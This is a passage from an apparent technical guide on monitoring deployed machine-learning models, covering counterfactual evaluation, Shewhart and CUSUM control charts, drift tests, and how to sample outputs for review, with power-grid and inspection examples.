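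In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that recommends ways to prevent overloads on a grid. They describe establishing the truth about preventive actions as a major challenge, partly because an operator can often avoid the same overload in several ways. In a simulation, they measured how long the operator took, how much the operator changed on the grid, and how far equipment remained outside its limits. These measures show whether the operator's response worked, but not whether the original warning was right.

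Silent parallel running avoids the problem by hiding the model's outputs from the people who could act on them. The model runs on live data and its predictions are logged, while operators continue to use the fallback. Similarly, TrønderEnergi's system stores the predictions of all eight models every day but submits only one per sub-grid. When a large new consumer joined one sub-grid in August 2019, the stored predictions showed that the model based on the previous week's measurements was the most accurate for the 10 to 12 days the other models took to adapt.

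But operators who can't see the model's predictions still do routine maintenance, which prevents some of the predicted failures. Silent running also doesn't show how operators would respond to the model's warnings. Credible warnings of dangerous failures should still reach operators, even if acting on them biases the statistics, so the method suits a trial period, a new version of a model, or low-stakes outputs.

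Once a model is in use and operators act on its forecasts, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. For electricity load, this can be simple arithmetic. If the forecast was 9,700 megawatts, the operator asked factories to cut 200, and the meters then read 9,500, the forecast was probably right. Any error in the estimated 200-megawatt cut also makes the forecast's score wrong.

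Checking predictions of equipment failure requires comparing machines that were serviced after a warning with machines that were not. Suppose a model issues 40 warnings. Crews service 30 of the machines, and none of those fails. The other 10 have to wait for parts, and 6 of them fail. Counting only actual failures, the model was right in 6 cases out of 40, or 15%. If the serviced machines would have failed at the same rate without service as the ones that waited, it was right in 24 out of 40, or 60%.

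The second figure is reliable only if the two groups are alike. If the crews went first to the machines in the worst condition, 60% is too low. Examining the replaced parts would help, although a worn bearing doesn't prove that the machine would have failed within the month. The analyst could also leave out every warning that someone acted on, but those are the ones operators took most seriously.

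## Detecting a lasting change in accuracy

If a model's hourly errors scatter around zero, some shifts will contain several large errors by chance, even when the model has not changed. An operator who stopped using the model after each such shift would usually be overreacting, but always attributing large errors to chance would mean missing a real decline. Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s to monitor production lines, provide a rule for distinguishing chance variation from a lasting change. An analyst can apply them to the errors in a prediction log.

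The charts use standardised errors. To calculate one, the analyst subtracts the model's usual mean error from the new error and divides the result by the usual standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Suppose that over three good months the load forecast had a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. A forecast that is 300 megawatts too low then has a standardised error of −3.

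### The Shewhart chart

The Shewhart chart plots each standardised error in order and raises an alarm when one is above +3 or below −3. For the load forecast, an error of more than 300 megawatts in either direction raises an alarm.

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 0.27% of them will cross these limits by chance. The average run length is the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a maker of statistics software, gives a figure of 370 readings for this chart when nothing has changed, or about 15 days of hourly forecasts. Run lengths vary widely, though, so half of the false alarms will come within 11 days of the last one, and about 86% of months will contain at least one.

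The chart is slow to find small shifts because it uses only the latest reading to decide whether to raise an alarm. If the model starts running 100 megawatts low, which is one standard deviation, each hourly reading has a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so the alarm takes 44 hours on average. Some analysts add rules about consecutive readings. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which the plotted values seem to have risen, but even these extra rules give no alarm until the 14th point, the seventh in a row above the centre line. Such rules also cause more false alarms. A run of seven readings on the same side of the centre line occurs by chance about every 127 readings, or about every five days for an hourly forecast.

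### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small errors in the same direction until together they are too large to be chance. Its formula is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here x(t) is the latest standardised error, and S starts at zero. Each reading subtracts the allowance k, usually 0.5, so S tends to fall while the model is performing normally. The maximum stops S from going below zero. Without it, S could fall far below zero during a long period of good accuracy, which would delay detection of a later decline.

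The table shows invented data for the ten hours after the load forecast begins to average 100 megawatts too low. Because this chart detects forecasts that are too low, x is positive when the actual load exceeds the forecast.

| Hour | Actual load minus forecast (MW) | x | S, with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
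| 5 | 190 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 130 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 7 | −20 | −0.2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 160 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 160 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

With h = 5, the alarm comes in the tenth hour. No single error was larger than 190 megawatts, so the Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm at any point.

The value of k depends on δ, the size of the shift the analyst wants to find, measured in standard deviations. Bourazas (2026), in a set of university slides titled *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule k = δ/2. The rule comes from comparing how likely each reading x is with the shift and without it. If errors are normal, the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ leaves x − δ/2, the amount the CUSUM adds for each reading. S is therefore a running total of the evidence for a shift, and it restarts whenever the evidence favours no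 shift. Bourazas notes that, among charts with the same average interval between false alarms, the chart with this k detects a shift of size δ soonest.

The same reasoning works for outputs that are either right or wrong. Suppose a classifier is normally wrong in 5% of cases and the analyst wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. Each wrong output adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to the running sum, and each correct one subtracts 0.054, so about 13 correct outputs cancel one error. The analyst has to calculate the alarm limit separately, because the tables for normally distributed errors do not apply.

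Positive and negative errors cancel out, so an analyst can also chart absolute errors. If normally distributed errors double in size, the average absolute error rises by about 1.3 times the absolute error's original standard deviation, which is enough for a CUSUM to detect quickly.

### How long an alarm takes

The formula above detects errors in one direction only. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this one-sided chart averages 931 readings between false alarms, according to tables from the statistics software company SAS. Most analysts run a second chart for errors in the other direction, which reduces the average to 465 readings for the pair, or about 19 days for an hourly load forecast. With one chart or two, a shift of one standard deviation takes an average of 10.4 readings to detect, so the operator would learn in about ten hours, on average, that the forecast had begun to run 100 megawatts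 low.

The next table gives average run lengths in hours for several settings, covering both directions. The CUSUM figures come from SAS, and the Shewhart figures follow from the normal distribution.

| Chart | No change (false alarm) | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limits at ±3 | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
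| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 6 | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 358 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

Raising h from 5 to 6 delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two hours and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. The delay is worth accepting in a control room that already has too many alarms.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the model's normal standard deviation. If the three reference months were unusually calm and the estimate is 10% too low, every standardised error is too large. False alarms would then occur about every 195 hours instead of every 465, according to a standard approximation.

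### One large error

A CUSUM is poor at catching an isolated error. Suppose the load forecast is 400 megawatts too low for one hour, an error of four standard deviations. Starting from zero, S rises to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which is below the limit of 5. If the next errors are close to zero, S falls by 0.5 an hour and is back at zero seven hours later, so the operator never gets an alarm. When S starts at zero, a single error has to exceed 5.5 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, though a smaller error is enough if S is already high.

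The Shewhart chart detects the 400-megawatt error immediately because it exceeds the 300-megawatt limit. An analyst can run both charts on the same log, but doing so produces a false alarm about every nine days. Even with both charts, an error can recur every week undetected if it is too small for the Shewhart chart and too brief for the CUSUM.

### When errors are correlated

The run lengths in the table also assume that each error is independent of the one before, which is often untrue of load forecasts. If a cold front arrives early, the forecast will be too low at 14:00, and probably at 15:00 and 16:00 for the same reason.

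Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts*, examined the hourly day-ahead load forecasts that grid operators published for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019. Each hour's error was strongly related to the error an hour earlier. The forecasts were also biased, with actual load exceeding them by 881 megawatt-hours on average (standard deviation 2,150). They tended to be too low on weekdays and too high at weekends, especially on Saturdays.

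Correlation between errors can make a CUSUM raise a false alarm. Suppose the correlation between one hour's error and the next is 0.8. An error of 2.5 standard deviations is then followed, on average, by errors of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3. With k = 0.5, S goes from 2.0 to 3.5, 4.6 and 5.4, and the alarm sounds in the fourth hour although the model is no worse than before. If the errors were independent, S would reach 2.0 and then usually fall. Errors of at least 2.5 standard deviations occur in about 1.2% of hours, so the operator could not count on 19 days between false alarms. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many earlier studies in which standard charts gave seriously misleading results on data of this kind.

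The usual remedy is to predict each error from the one before and chart only the difference between the actual and predicted errors, called the residual. If the last error was −200 megawatts and the correlation is 0.8, the predicted error is −160, so an actual error of −180 leaves a residual of −20. The residuals are roughly independent, so the interval between false alarms returns to 465 hours. But detection becomes much slower. A lasting shift of 100 megawatts appears in full in the first residual, but after that the prediction accounts for 80 of the 100 each hour. The remaining 20 megawatts are only a third of a standard deviation of the residuals, and the same CUSUM takes about three and a half days to detect a shift that small, instead of ten hours. The delay is hard to avoid, because a lasting fault and an early cold front produce the same errors for the first several hours.

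Charting one reading a day is simpler. Errors at 18:00 on successive days are usually less correlated than errors an hour apart, and comparing only 18:00 readings removes the daily pattern. The drawback is again the delay, since ten readings take ten days.

A chart should not simply use zero as the normal error. In the German data, the bias of 881 is 0.41 standard deviations, so a CUSUM centred on zero would raise an alarm every two or three days, even if the errors were independent. Centring the chart on last year's average is better but still not safe, because the average shortfall was 1,555 megawatt-hours in 2016, 299 in 2018 and 1,223 in 2019. Möbius and colleagues corrected the forecasts with a simple model that predicts the next error from past ones, which reduced the mean squared error by 26%. Where errors are this predictable, it makes sense to correct the forecast before charting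 the remaining errors.

Not all load forecasts have this problem. *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) reports so little correlation between its forecast errors that treating them as independent was reasonable. Before trusting any run length from a table, an analyst can check for correlation by plotting each error against the previous one.

### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

When outcomes take a month to arrive, a CUSUM that needs ten readings may detect a fault far too late, so analysts turn to evidence that is available immediately. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, distinguishes feature drift (a change in a model's inputs), prediction drift (a change in its outputs) and concept drift (a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes). Feature and prediction drift can be harmless, but concept drift usually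 makes the model less accurate and is hard to detect without outcomes.

**Tests on inputs** compare recent data with data from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time, such as temperature. For every value, it calculates the share of readings at or below that value in each period, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. With 100 readings per period, the difference must exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. With 4,000 readings per period, about 0.03 is enough. The test can therefore miss a serious change if there are too few readings, and with enough readings it will detect changes too slight to matter.

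The test assumes that the readings are independent and that the reference period represents normal conditions. Hourly temperatures are far from independent. A hundred consecutive hours cover only four days, whose weather will almost always differ from that of the year as a whole. Testing many inputs adds false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 independent inputs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

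Tests on inputs cannot detect concept drift. For example, rooftop solar panels lower demand from the grid at noon on a sunny day, but the inputs used to predict that demand, temperature, cloud cover and the calendar, look the same as before.

In some experiments, accuracy does fall when the inputs change. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers tested it on images from other manufacturers' equipment, from patients of other ages and from another hospital department. Their drift monitor, which included a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected sudden changes of all three kinds, and the model was less accurate on every new set of images. But the developers chose changes they had reason to expect would matter, and the many changes in ordinary hospital data may reduce accuracy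 less.

**Tests on outputs** check whether the model has started to give different answers. Suppose the thermal-image classifier from the earlier example normally flags 50 in every 1,000 transformers, and this month it flags 80. By chance alone, the number would usually stay within about 14 of 50, so something has changed. The cause could be the classifier, a new camera, or the condition of the transformers after a heatwave. Attributing the change to the classifier assumes that the true rate of transformer faults has stayed the same.

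These tests fail when errors offset each other. If the classifier starts missing ten faulty transformers a month and flagging ten sound ones, the number flagged stays at 50. The tests also fail if a model gives the same mix of answers as before but assigns them to the wrong cases.

**Estimates from stated confidence** approximate accuracy itself. If a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, 30 with 80% and 10 with 60%, and its confidence is well calibrated, about 57 + 24 + 6 = 87 of the 100 answers should be right. The analyst can calculate this as soon as the model has answered. For a numerical forecast, the analyst can similarly estimate the size of the model's errors from the width of its stated range.

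Stated probabilities give a reliable estimate of accuracy only if they are well calibrated. In the earlier calibration table, the probabilities implied that 82 of the 100 peak forecasts would put the peak on the right side of 9,500 megawatts, and 79 did. Although those totals are close, the model's 90% forecasts were right only 60% of the time. If the model gave fifty such forecasts during a hot spell, the estimate would be 45 right, but the true number might be 30.

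An analyst can correct for this by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy previously observed at that level, here 60% instead of 90%. This helps as long as the relation between confidence and accuracy has not changed. If drift has made the model less accurate but left it just as confident, the corrected estimate will not fall. The method can therefore detect an increase in cases where the model has low confidence, but not a loss of accuracy in cases where its confidence is still high.

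### Drift tests against performance monitoring

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. They tracked the accuracy of a learned classifier that checked each X-ray for 14 conditions, and also ran drift tests on the images, on the classifier's outputs and on both together.

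The accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it. The average AUROC across conditions hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic. The combined drift test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 patients and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

The researchers also created artificial drift by changing the mix of patients. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images it did not reach significance at any level of drift they tried. An hourly load forecast takes five and a half months to produce 4,000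 readings. A forecast's inputs are simpler than X-rays, so a test may need fewer readings, but these results suggest that operators can't count on a drift test to react within a shift.

Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance is not a good substitute for detecting drift. Their result also supports a less favourable view of drift tests, because if the classifier remained as accurate as before on its 14 conditions, an operator who cared only about those conditions gained little from the alarm. But the classifier had no category for COVID-19, so a score averaged over the old conditions could not show how it handled the new disease. The average also hid smaller changes. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

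Drift tests add more when outcomes are slow to arrive. Kore and colleagues consider performance monitoring essential, and they note that when prompt outcomes already show a loss of accuracy, drift detection does not make the system safer, though it can help explain the cause. When outcomes are late or expensive, an institution can use a drift alarm to decide when to pay experts to check a new sample. A grid operator with hourly meter readings should therefore start with a chart of errors, while drift tests are more useful to a plant that waits months to learn whether a maintenance warning was right.

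More recent work tries to identify which drift matters. Leest and colleagues report from interviews and case studies that tests comparing two samples raise too many alerts when nobody has specified what normal data look like. In their example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and an alert shows that page visits by younger users have dropped. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older customers, which requires no action; a competitor's sale that has changed customers' behaviour, which requires retraining; or a fault in the data feed, which requires a repair. The test gives the same result in all three cases, so engineers need other information, such as error logs and campaign dates, to choose between them. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, evaluate the monitoring of chest X-rays without outcomes. As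 their title suggests, a detectable shift may not affect the model's task, and even one that does may not be harmful.

Control charts can also monitor inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies them to incoming medical images in 60-day simulations with 100 images a day. The method detected switches from chest X-rays to other kinds of image, from adults to children, and from one hospital dataset to another. These changes are abrupt, which makes them much easier to detect than a gradual change in the patients a hospital serves.

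### A maintenance system with several monitors

CISA gives the example of a predictive-maintenance system that recommends when to take equipment out of service and can read plant data but not change anything in the plant. A control chart flags outliers in the model's predicted downtime, and live dashboards track the model's performance, ideally on the same screens that operators use for the plant.

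The control chart in this example monitors outputs, so it has the weaknesses of any output test. If the model normally predicts about eight hours of downtime a month for a generator and suddenly predicts 40, the chart will raise an alarm, but the generator may really be failing, in which case the model is working correctly. A frozen vibration sensor could keep the prediction at eight hours while a bearing wears out, and the chart would not raise an alarm because it looks for outliers and the value has not changed.

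An operator can cover these gaps by adding the other methods. A simple check on inputs, such as an alarm when a vibration reading has not changed for an hour, would find the frozen sensor. A CUSUM of right and wrong warnings would measure accuracy directly, but slowly. Suppose the model issues four warnings a month for a plant with 20 generators, and each warning has a 30-day limit. Even if the chart needed only ten results to detect a decline, the model would take two and a half months to issue ten warnings, and the last would take another month to resolve. During that time, the checks on inputs and outputs are the only automatic protection, and inspections by the maintenance crew are the best independent evidence.

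The same guidance gives a fictional business case for using AI on a generator that aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Downtime and maintenance costs are useful for deciding whether the system was worth buying, but they are poor indicators of drift. Downtime on one generator depends on a few breakdowns a year, and a mild winter can lower it even as the model gets worse.

CISA advises operators to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives, and to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. Its example specifies no reference period, alarm limit or acceptable interval between false alarms, and the guidance includes no results from a plant that has used the scheme. Engineers who install such a system will have to choose those values from their own records, and they should check whether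 the predictions are independent before relying on a published run length.

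## Finding errors that come and go

Control charts and drift tests can easily miss an intermittent error, so operators need to re-examine individual outputs to find one. Few have time to check them all, so most have to decide how many to check and which ones.

In an invented example, a power company flies drones along its lines, and a classifier decides from each photograph whether the insulator is sound or cracked. It classifies 2,000 photographs a day and gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. An inspector has time to re-examine 100 photographs a day. For simplicity, this inspector recognises every error they see, though real reviewers miss some.

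### What makes errors intermittent

Many intermittent errors come from rare inputs. If one photograph in 20 shows a wet insulator and one in 20 has the sun low behind it, and the two are unrelated, only one in 400 shows both. A set of 10,000 training photographs would contain about 25 of these, perhaps too few for the classifier to learn from. Other conditions, such as fog, may be missing from the training data. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) lists incomplete training data, a lack of unusual scenarios, and errors and corruption in the data a system receives in operation among the root causes of failure. In all these cases, the classifier stays the same, and its errors start when the condition arrives and stop when it passes.

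A brief sensor fault has the same effect. If condensation covers a camera lens for ten minutes, the classifier gets blurred photographs during that time. Nobody noticed Tensio's two-month data fault while it was happening, so a ten-minute fault could easily go unnoticed too. Leest and colleagues note that failures often occur in small subsets of cases, where overall measures do not show them.

Language models add random variation because the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) by a random draw, weighted by the probabilities the model calculates. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, researchers gave models the same description of a hospital patient five times, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40%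 of the time. Doctors also disagree about these cases, so a changed recommendation was not necessarily an error.

Engineers can set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always take the most probable token, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero. With software whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 were the same.

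Rounding matters most when the model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Removing the variation makes an error easier to reproduce and investigate, but the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

Average scores can hide this variation. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, ChatGPT read the records of 24 knee-replacement patients three times in May 2026, deciding each time whether each of 17 clinical features was present. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed features and features wrongly marked as present, was 0.893, 0.896 and 0.904. Yet 24 of the 408 decisions (5.9%) differed between runs.

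### Independent, clustered and confined errors

The best way to sample depends on how the errors are arranged. If errors are independent, one wrong conclusion doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong, and the inspector can do no better than draw photographs at random. If errors cluster in runs or patches, the inspector should spread the reviews over many times and places. If errors are confined to one condition, the inspector should review extra photographs from that condition.

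A language model's errors are closest to independent when it is run repeatedly on a single prompt, because the software draws a new sample each time. Errors on different prompts are less independent, since some prompts are much harder than others.

The German load forecasts described earlier had errors clustered in time, with each hour's error resembling the last. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026) documents errors clustered in space, made by classifiers that label each pixel of an image recording many wavelengths of light. In two scenes, the 15 inspection sites chosen where the classifier was least certain covered 57% and 53% of the wrong pixels. The best sites chosen without regard to uncertainty covered 21% and 31%. If the errors had been spread evenly, the choice of sites would have mattered little. But in another scene, the 15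 uncertain sites covered only 4% of the errors.

In the knee-replacement records, ChatGPT made errors more often on one feature than on the others. That feature was arthritis with an unusual cause, such as an old injury. Its error rate was 12.5%, against 4.8% for the other 16 features together. Across all 80 patients, ChatGPT got 71 of 1,360 decisions wrong, and ten of those errors concerned this feature. Only eight patients had this kind of arthritis. ChatGPT identified four of them and wrongly identified six other patients as having it.

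### How many cases to review

Start with independent errors. Each of the classifier's conclusions has a probability p = 0.005 of being wrong, so the probability that one reviewed case is correct is 1 − p, and the probability that n reviewed cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(at least one error among n reviews) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one error in 100 random reviews is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.606, or about 39%. The inspector will find nothing on about three days out of five. A 95% chance of finding an error requires about 600 reviews, because solving 0.995ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598.

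The formula slightly overstates the number of reviews needed, because the inspector never draws the same photograph twice. If exactly 10 of the day's 2,000 conclusions are wrong, about 520 reviews are enough to find at least one error. Even 600 reviews would find only three of the ten on average.

Since most reviews of 100 find nothing, the inspector needs to know what a clean review means. It doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. The usual approach is to ask how high the error rate could be and still produce a clean review 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

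Upper limit on p (95% confidence) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean reviews, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 wrong conclusions a day. After 600, the limit is 0.5%, or 10 a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean reviews, a month's work for this inspector. The result is valid only if the rate stays the same all month.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one prompt. A prompt that fails once in 100 runs on average has a 95% chance of passing five runs in a row, but only a 22% chance of passing 150. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate test. Five runs per prompt gave an accurate average failure rate but missed many of the prompts that could fail. Qwen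 2.5 7B, a small open model, gave unsafe responses 7.5% of the time in both tests, but of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in the first five runs, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the longer test. For Gemma 3n E4B, the unsafe rate was 0.63% in both tests, and 3.8% of the prompts that passed the first five runs failed in the longer test.

Some of those failures are probably false. Broadwater and Broadwater used software to judge the responses, and when one of them checked a sample of 200, about a fifth of the failures the software had reported were not failures. A single mistaken judgement in 150 runs is enough for a prompt to count as failing.

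### Reviewing one condition more heavily

Now suppose the classifier's errors are mostly confined to one condition. Of the day's 2,000 photographs, 100 were taken in fog, and these include 8 of the 10 errors. The other 2 errors are among the 1,900 photographs taken in clear weather. The inspector reviews 80 fog photographs and 20 clear ones, drawn at random within each group. This method, called stratified sampling, finds an average of 6.4 errors in fog (80 × 8/100) and 0.02 in clear weather (20 × 2/1,900). A random draw of 100 photographs from the whole day would find an average of 0.5 errors.

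The drawback is that 6.4 errors in 100 reviews looks like an error rate of 6.4%, nearly 13 times the true rate. Weighting corrects this. Every photograph in a group has the same chance of being reviewed, so each reviewed photograph represents an equal share of the group, and its weight is the size of the group divided by the number reviewed from it.

| Group | Photographs | Reviewed | Weight | Errors found, on average | Estimated errors in group |
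|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Clear | 1,900 | 20 | 95 | 0.021 | 2 |

The estimated total is 10 errors in 2,000, which matches the true rate of 0.5%. Reviewers can also group cases by the model's confidence. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier methods that do this and sample at random within each group. It also describes methods that give individual cases different chances of selection. With those, a case with an 80% chance of selection gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, calculated as in the table. The method in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) can be used within each group to get more from the same number of reviews.

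The weighted estimate is right on average over many days but can be far off on any one day. On about 98 days in 100, the 20 clear-weather reviews contain no error, so the estimate for that group is zero. On the other two days they contain one error, which counts as 95. Twenty clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, or some 260 wrong conclusions among the 1,900. The inspector can lower this limit by combining days. After a month of 20 clean reviews a day, or 600 in total, the limit falls to 0.5%, or about 10 errors a day. The inspector can also review 50 photographs from each group, which lowers the one-day limit for clear weather from 14% to 6% but finds four errors a day instead of 6.4.

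Spending all 100 reviews on fog would find all eight errors, but the inspector would miss any new errors in clear weather. Suppose the company starts installing brown glass insulators, and the classifier misses cracks in them in clear weather. The inspector would never see these photographs, and weighting couldn't correct for this because there would be no clear-weather reviews to weight. If engineers meanwhile fixed the fog problem, the inspector's figures would improve while the total number of errors rose.

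Random reviews can also indicate how likely a new kind of error is. The Good–Turing method, which dates from 1953, divides the number of kinds of error seen exactly once by the number of cases reviewed. The result estimates the chance that the next case will show a new kind of error. If 600 random reviews turn up two errors caused by fog and one by glare, only glare has appeared once, so the estimate is 1/600, or about three errors of a new kind a day.

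*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on this chance that holds whenever the tester stops, even if they check results as they arrive. An ordinary 95% limit becomes too optimistic if a tester keeps checking it and stops on the first good day. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, the new limit was also tighter than limits based on simple Good–Turing estimates. The basic version requires cases drawn at random from actual use, but an extension allows other sampling if the tester accounts for the difference. The guarantee also assumes that the pattern of use stays fixed. That is reasonable in a test before release, but in a control room each season can bring conditions that earlier reviews could not have included.

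### When errors come in clusters

The drones take 20 photographs on each flight, and all 20 share a camera, a pilot and the weather. If one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, so reviewing all 20 gives less information about the overall error rate than reviewing 20 photographs from different flights. The design effect measures the loss:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases reviewed from each cluster, and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. r is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the predictions for each flight are either all right or all wrong. The formula comes from the variance of the number of errors in a cluster. If each case has variance v, the m cases contribute mv, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different cases contribute rv each. The total is mv[1 + (m − 1)r], which is the variance for independent cases, mv, multiplied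 by the design effect. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If r is 0.2 and the inspector reviews all 20 photographs from each of 30 flights, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 reviews are equivalent to only 125 independent ones. If none of the photographs contains an error, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 2.4% on the error rate, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent reviews. Reviewing two photographs from each of 300 flights takes the same amount of work but reduces the design effect to 1.2. The 600 reviews are then equivalent to 500 independent ones, and the limit is 0.6%.

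When errors cluster by flight, an inspector who finds one can look for more in the other photographs from that flight. The estimated error rate should exclude these extra reviews, or at least weight them separately, since the inspector chose them because of a known error.

Several outputs from the same record also form a cluster. The knee-replacement study calculated its margin of error by resampling whole patients, keeping each patient's 17 decisions together, which gave a range of 93.8% to 95.7% for accuracy. Treating all 1,360 decisions as independent would have given 93.6% to 96.0%, so clustering within patients made little difference to this figure. Because r can be large for photographs from one flight and close to zero for different questions about one patient, an analyst needs to measure it from past reviews.

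### Choosing which cases to check

The inspector could concentrate on fog only because someone already knew that fog was a problem. To find unknown problems, the inspector needs a signal that can rank every photograph. The easiest signal to obtain is the classifier's confidence, and the inspector reviews the least confident conclusions first. A novelty score measures how much a photograph differs from the training examples. A third signal is disagreement, either between two models or between one model's answers to slightly altered copies of the same photograph.

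Several studies have counted the errors found using these signals. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 12 selection rules with random selection on models that analyse computer code, allowing 200 reviews. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, with 400 reviews a month for 30 months. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tried to predict which correctly classified images a model would get wrong under mild disturbance. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts that had passed five runs by how likely they were to fail later, as predicted from their wording and meaning.

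| Task | Amount reviewed | Found by random draw | Found by low confidence | Found by another signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate code (Asgari and colleagues) | 200 cases | 41 errors | 83 to 92 errors | 97 errors (novelty) |
| Detecting malware (Herzog and colleagues) | 400 apps a month | 11.7% of errors | up to 31% | 18% (novelty) |
| Classifying disturbed images, two sets (*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*) | 20% of images | 20% of errors | 58% and 36% | 67% and 45% (altered copies) |
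| Unsafe responses, two models (Broadwater and Broadwater) | 10% of prompts | 10% of failing prompts | not tested | 25% and 19% (wording and meaning) |

For duplicate code, the figures come from the rule that found the most errors. Novelty has the highest figure, but its results varied enormously between models, while one of the confidence measures varied little. An operator with a single model would have reason to prefer that confidence measure. The duplicate-code models also made far more errors than the insulator classifier. Random selection found an error in one of every five reviews, so the study can't show how well the rules find errors that occur once in 200 cases.

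The rule that was best at finding errors gave poor estimates of overall accuracy. In the duplicate-code test, its estimates were typically off by about 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a random sample. Two rules that selected a wide variety of cases for review estimated accuracy to within about two points, but found no more errors than chance. An operator who wants to find errors and also estimate the error rate may do better with two samples, one targeted and one random.

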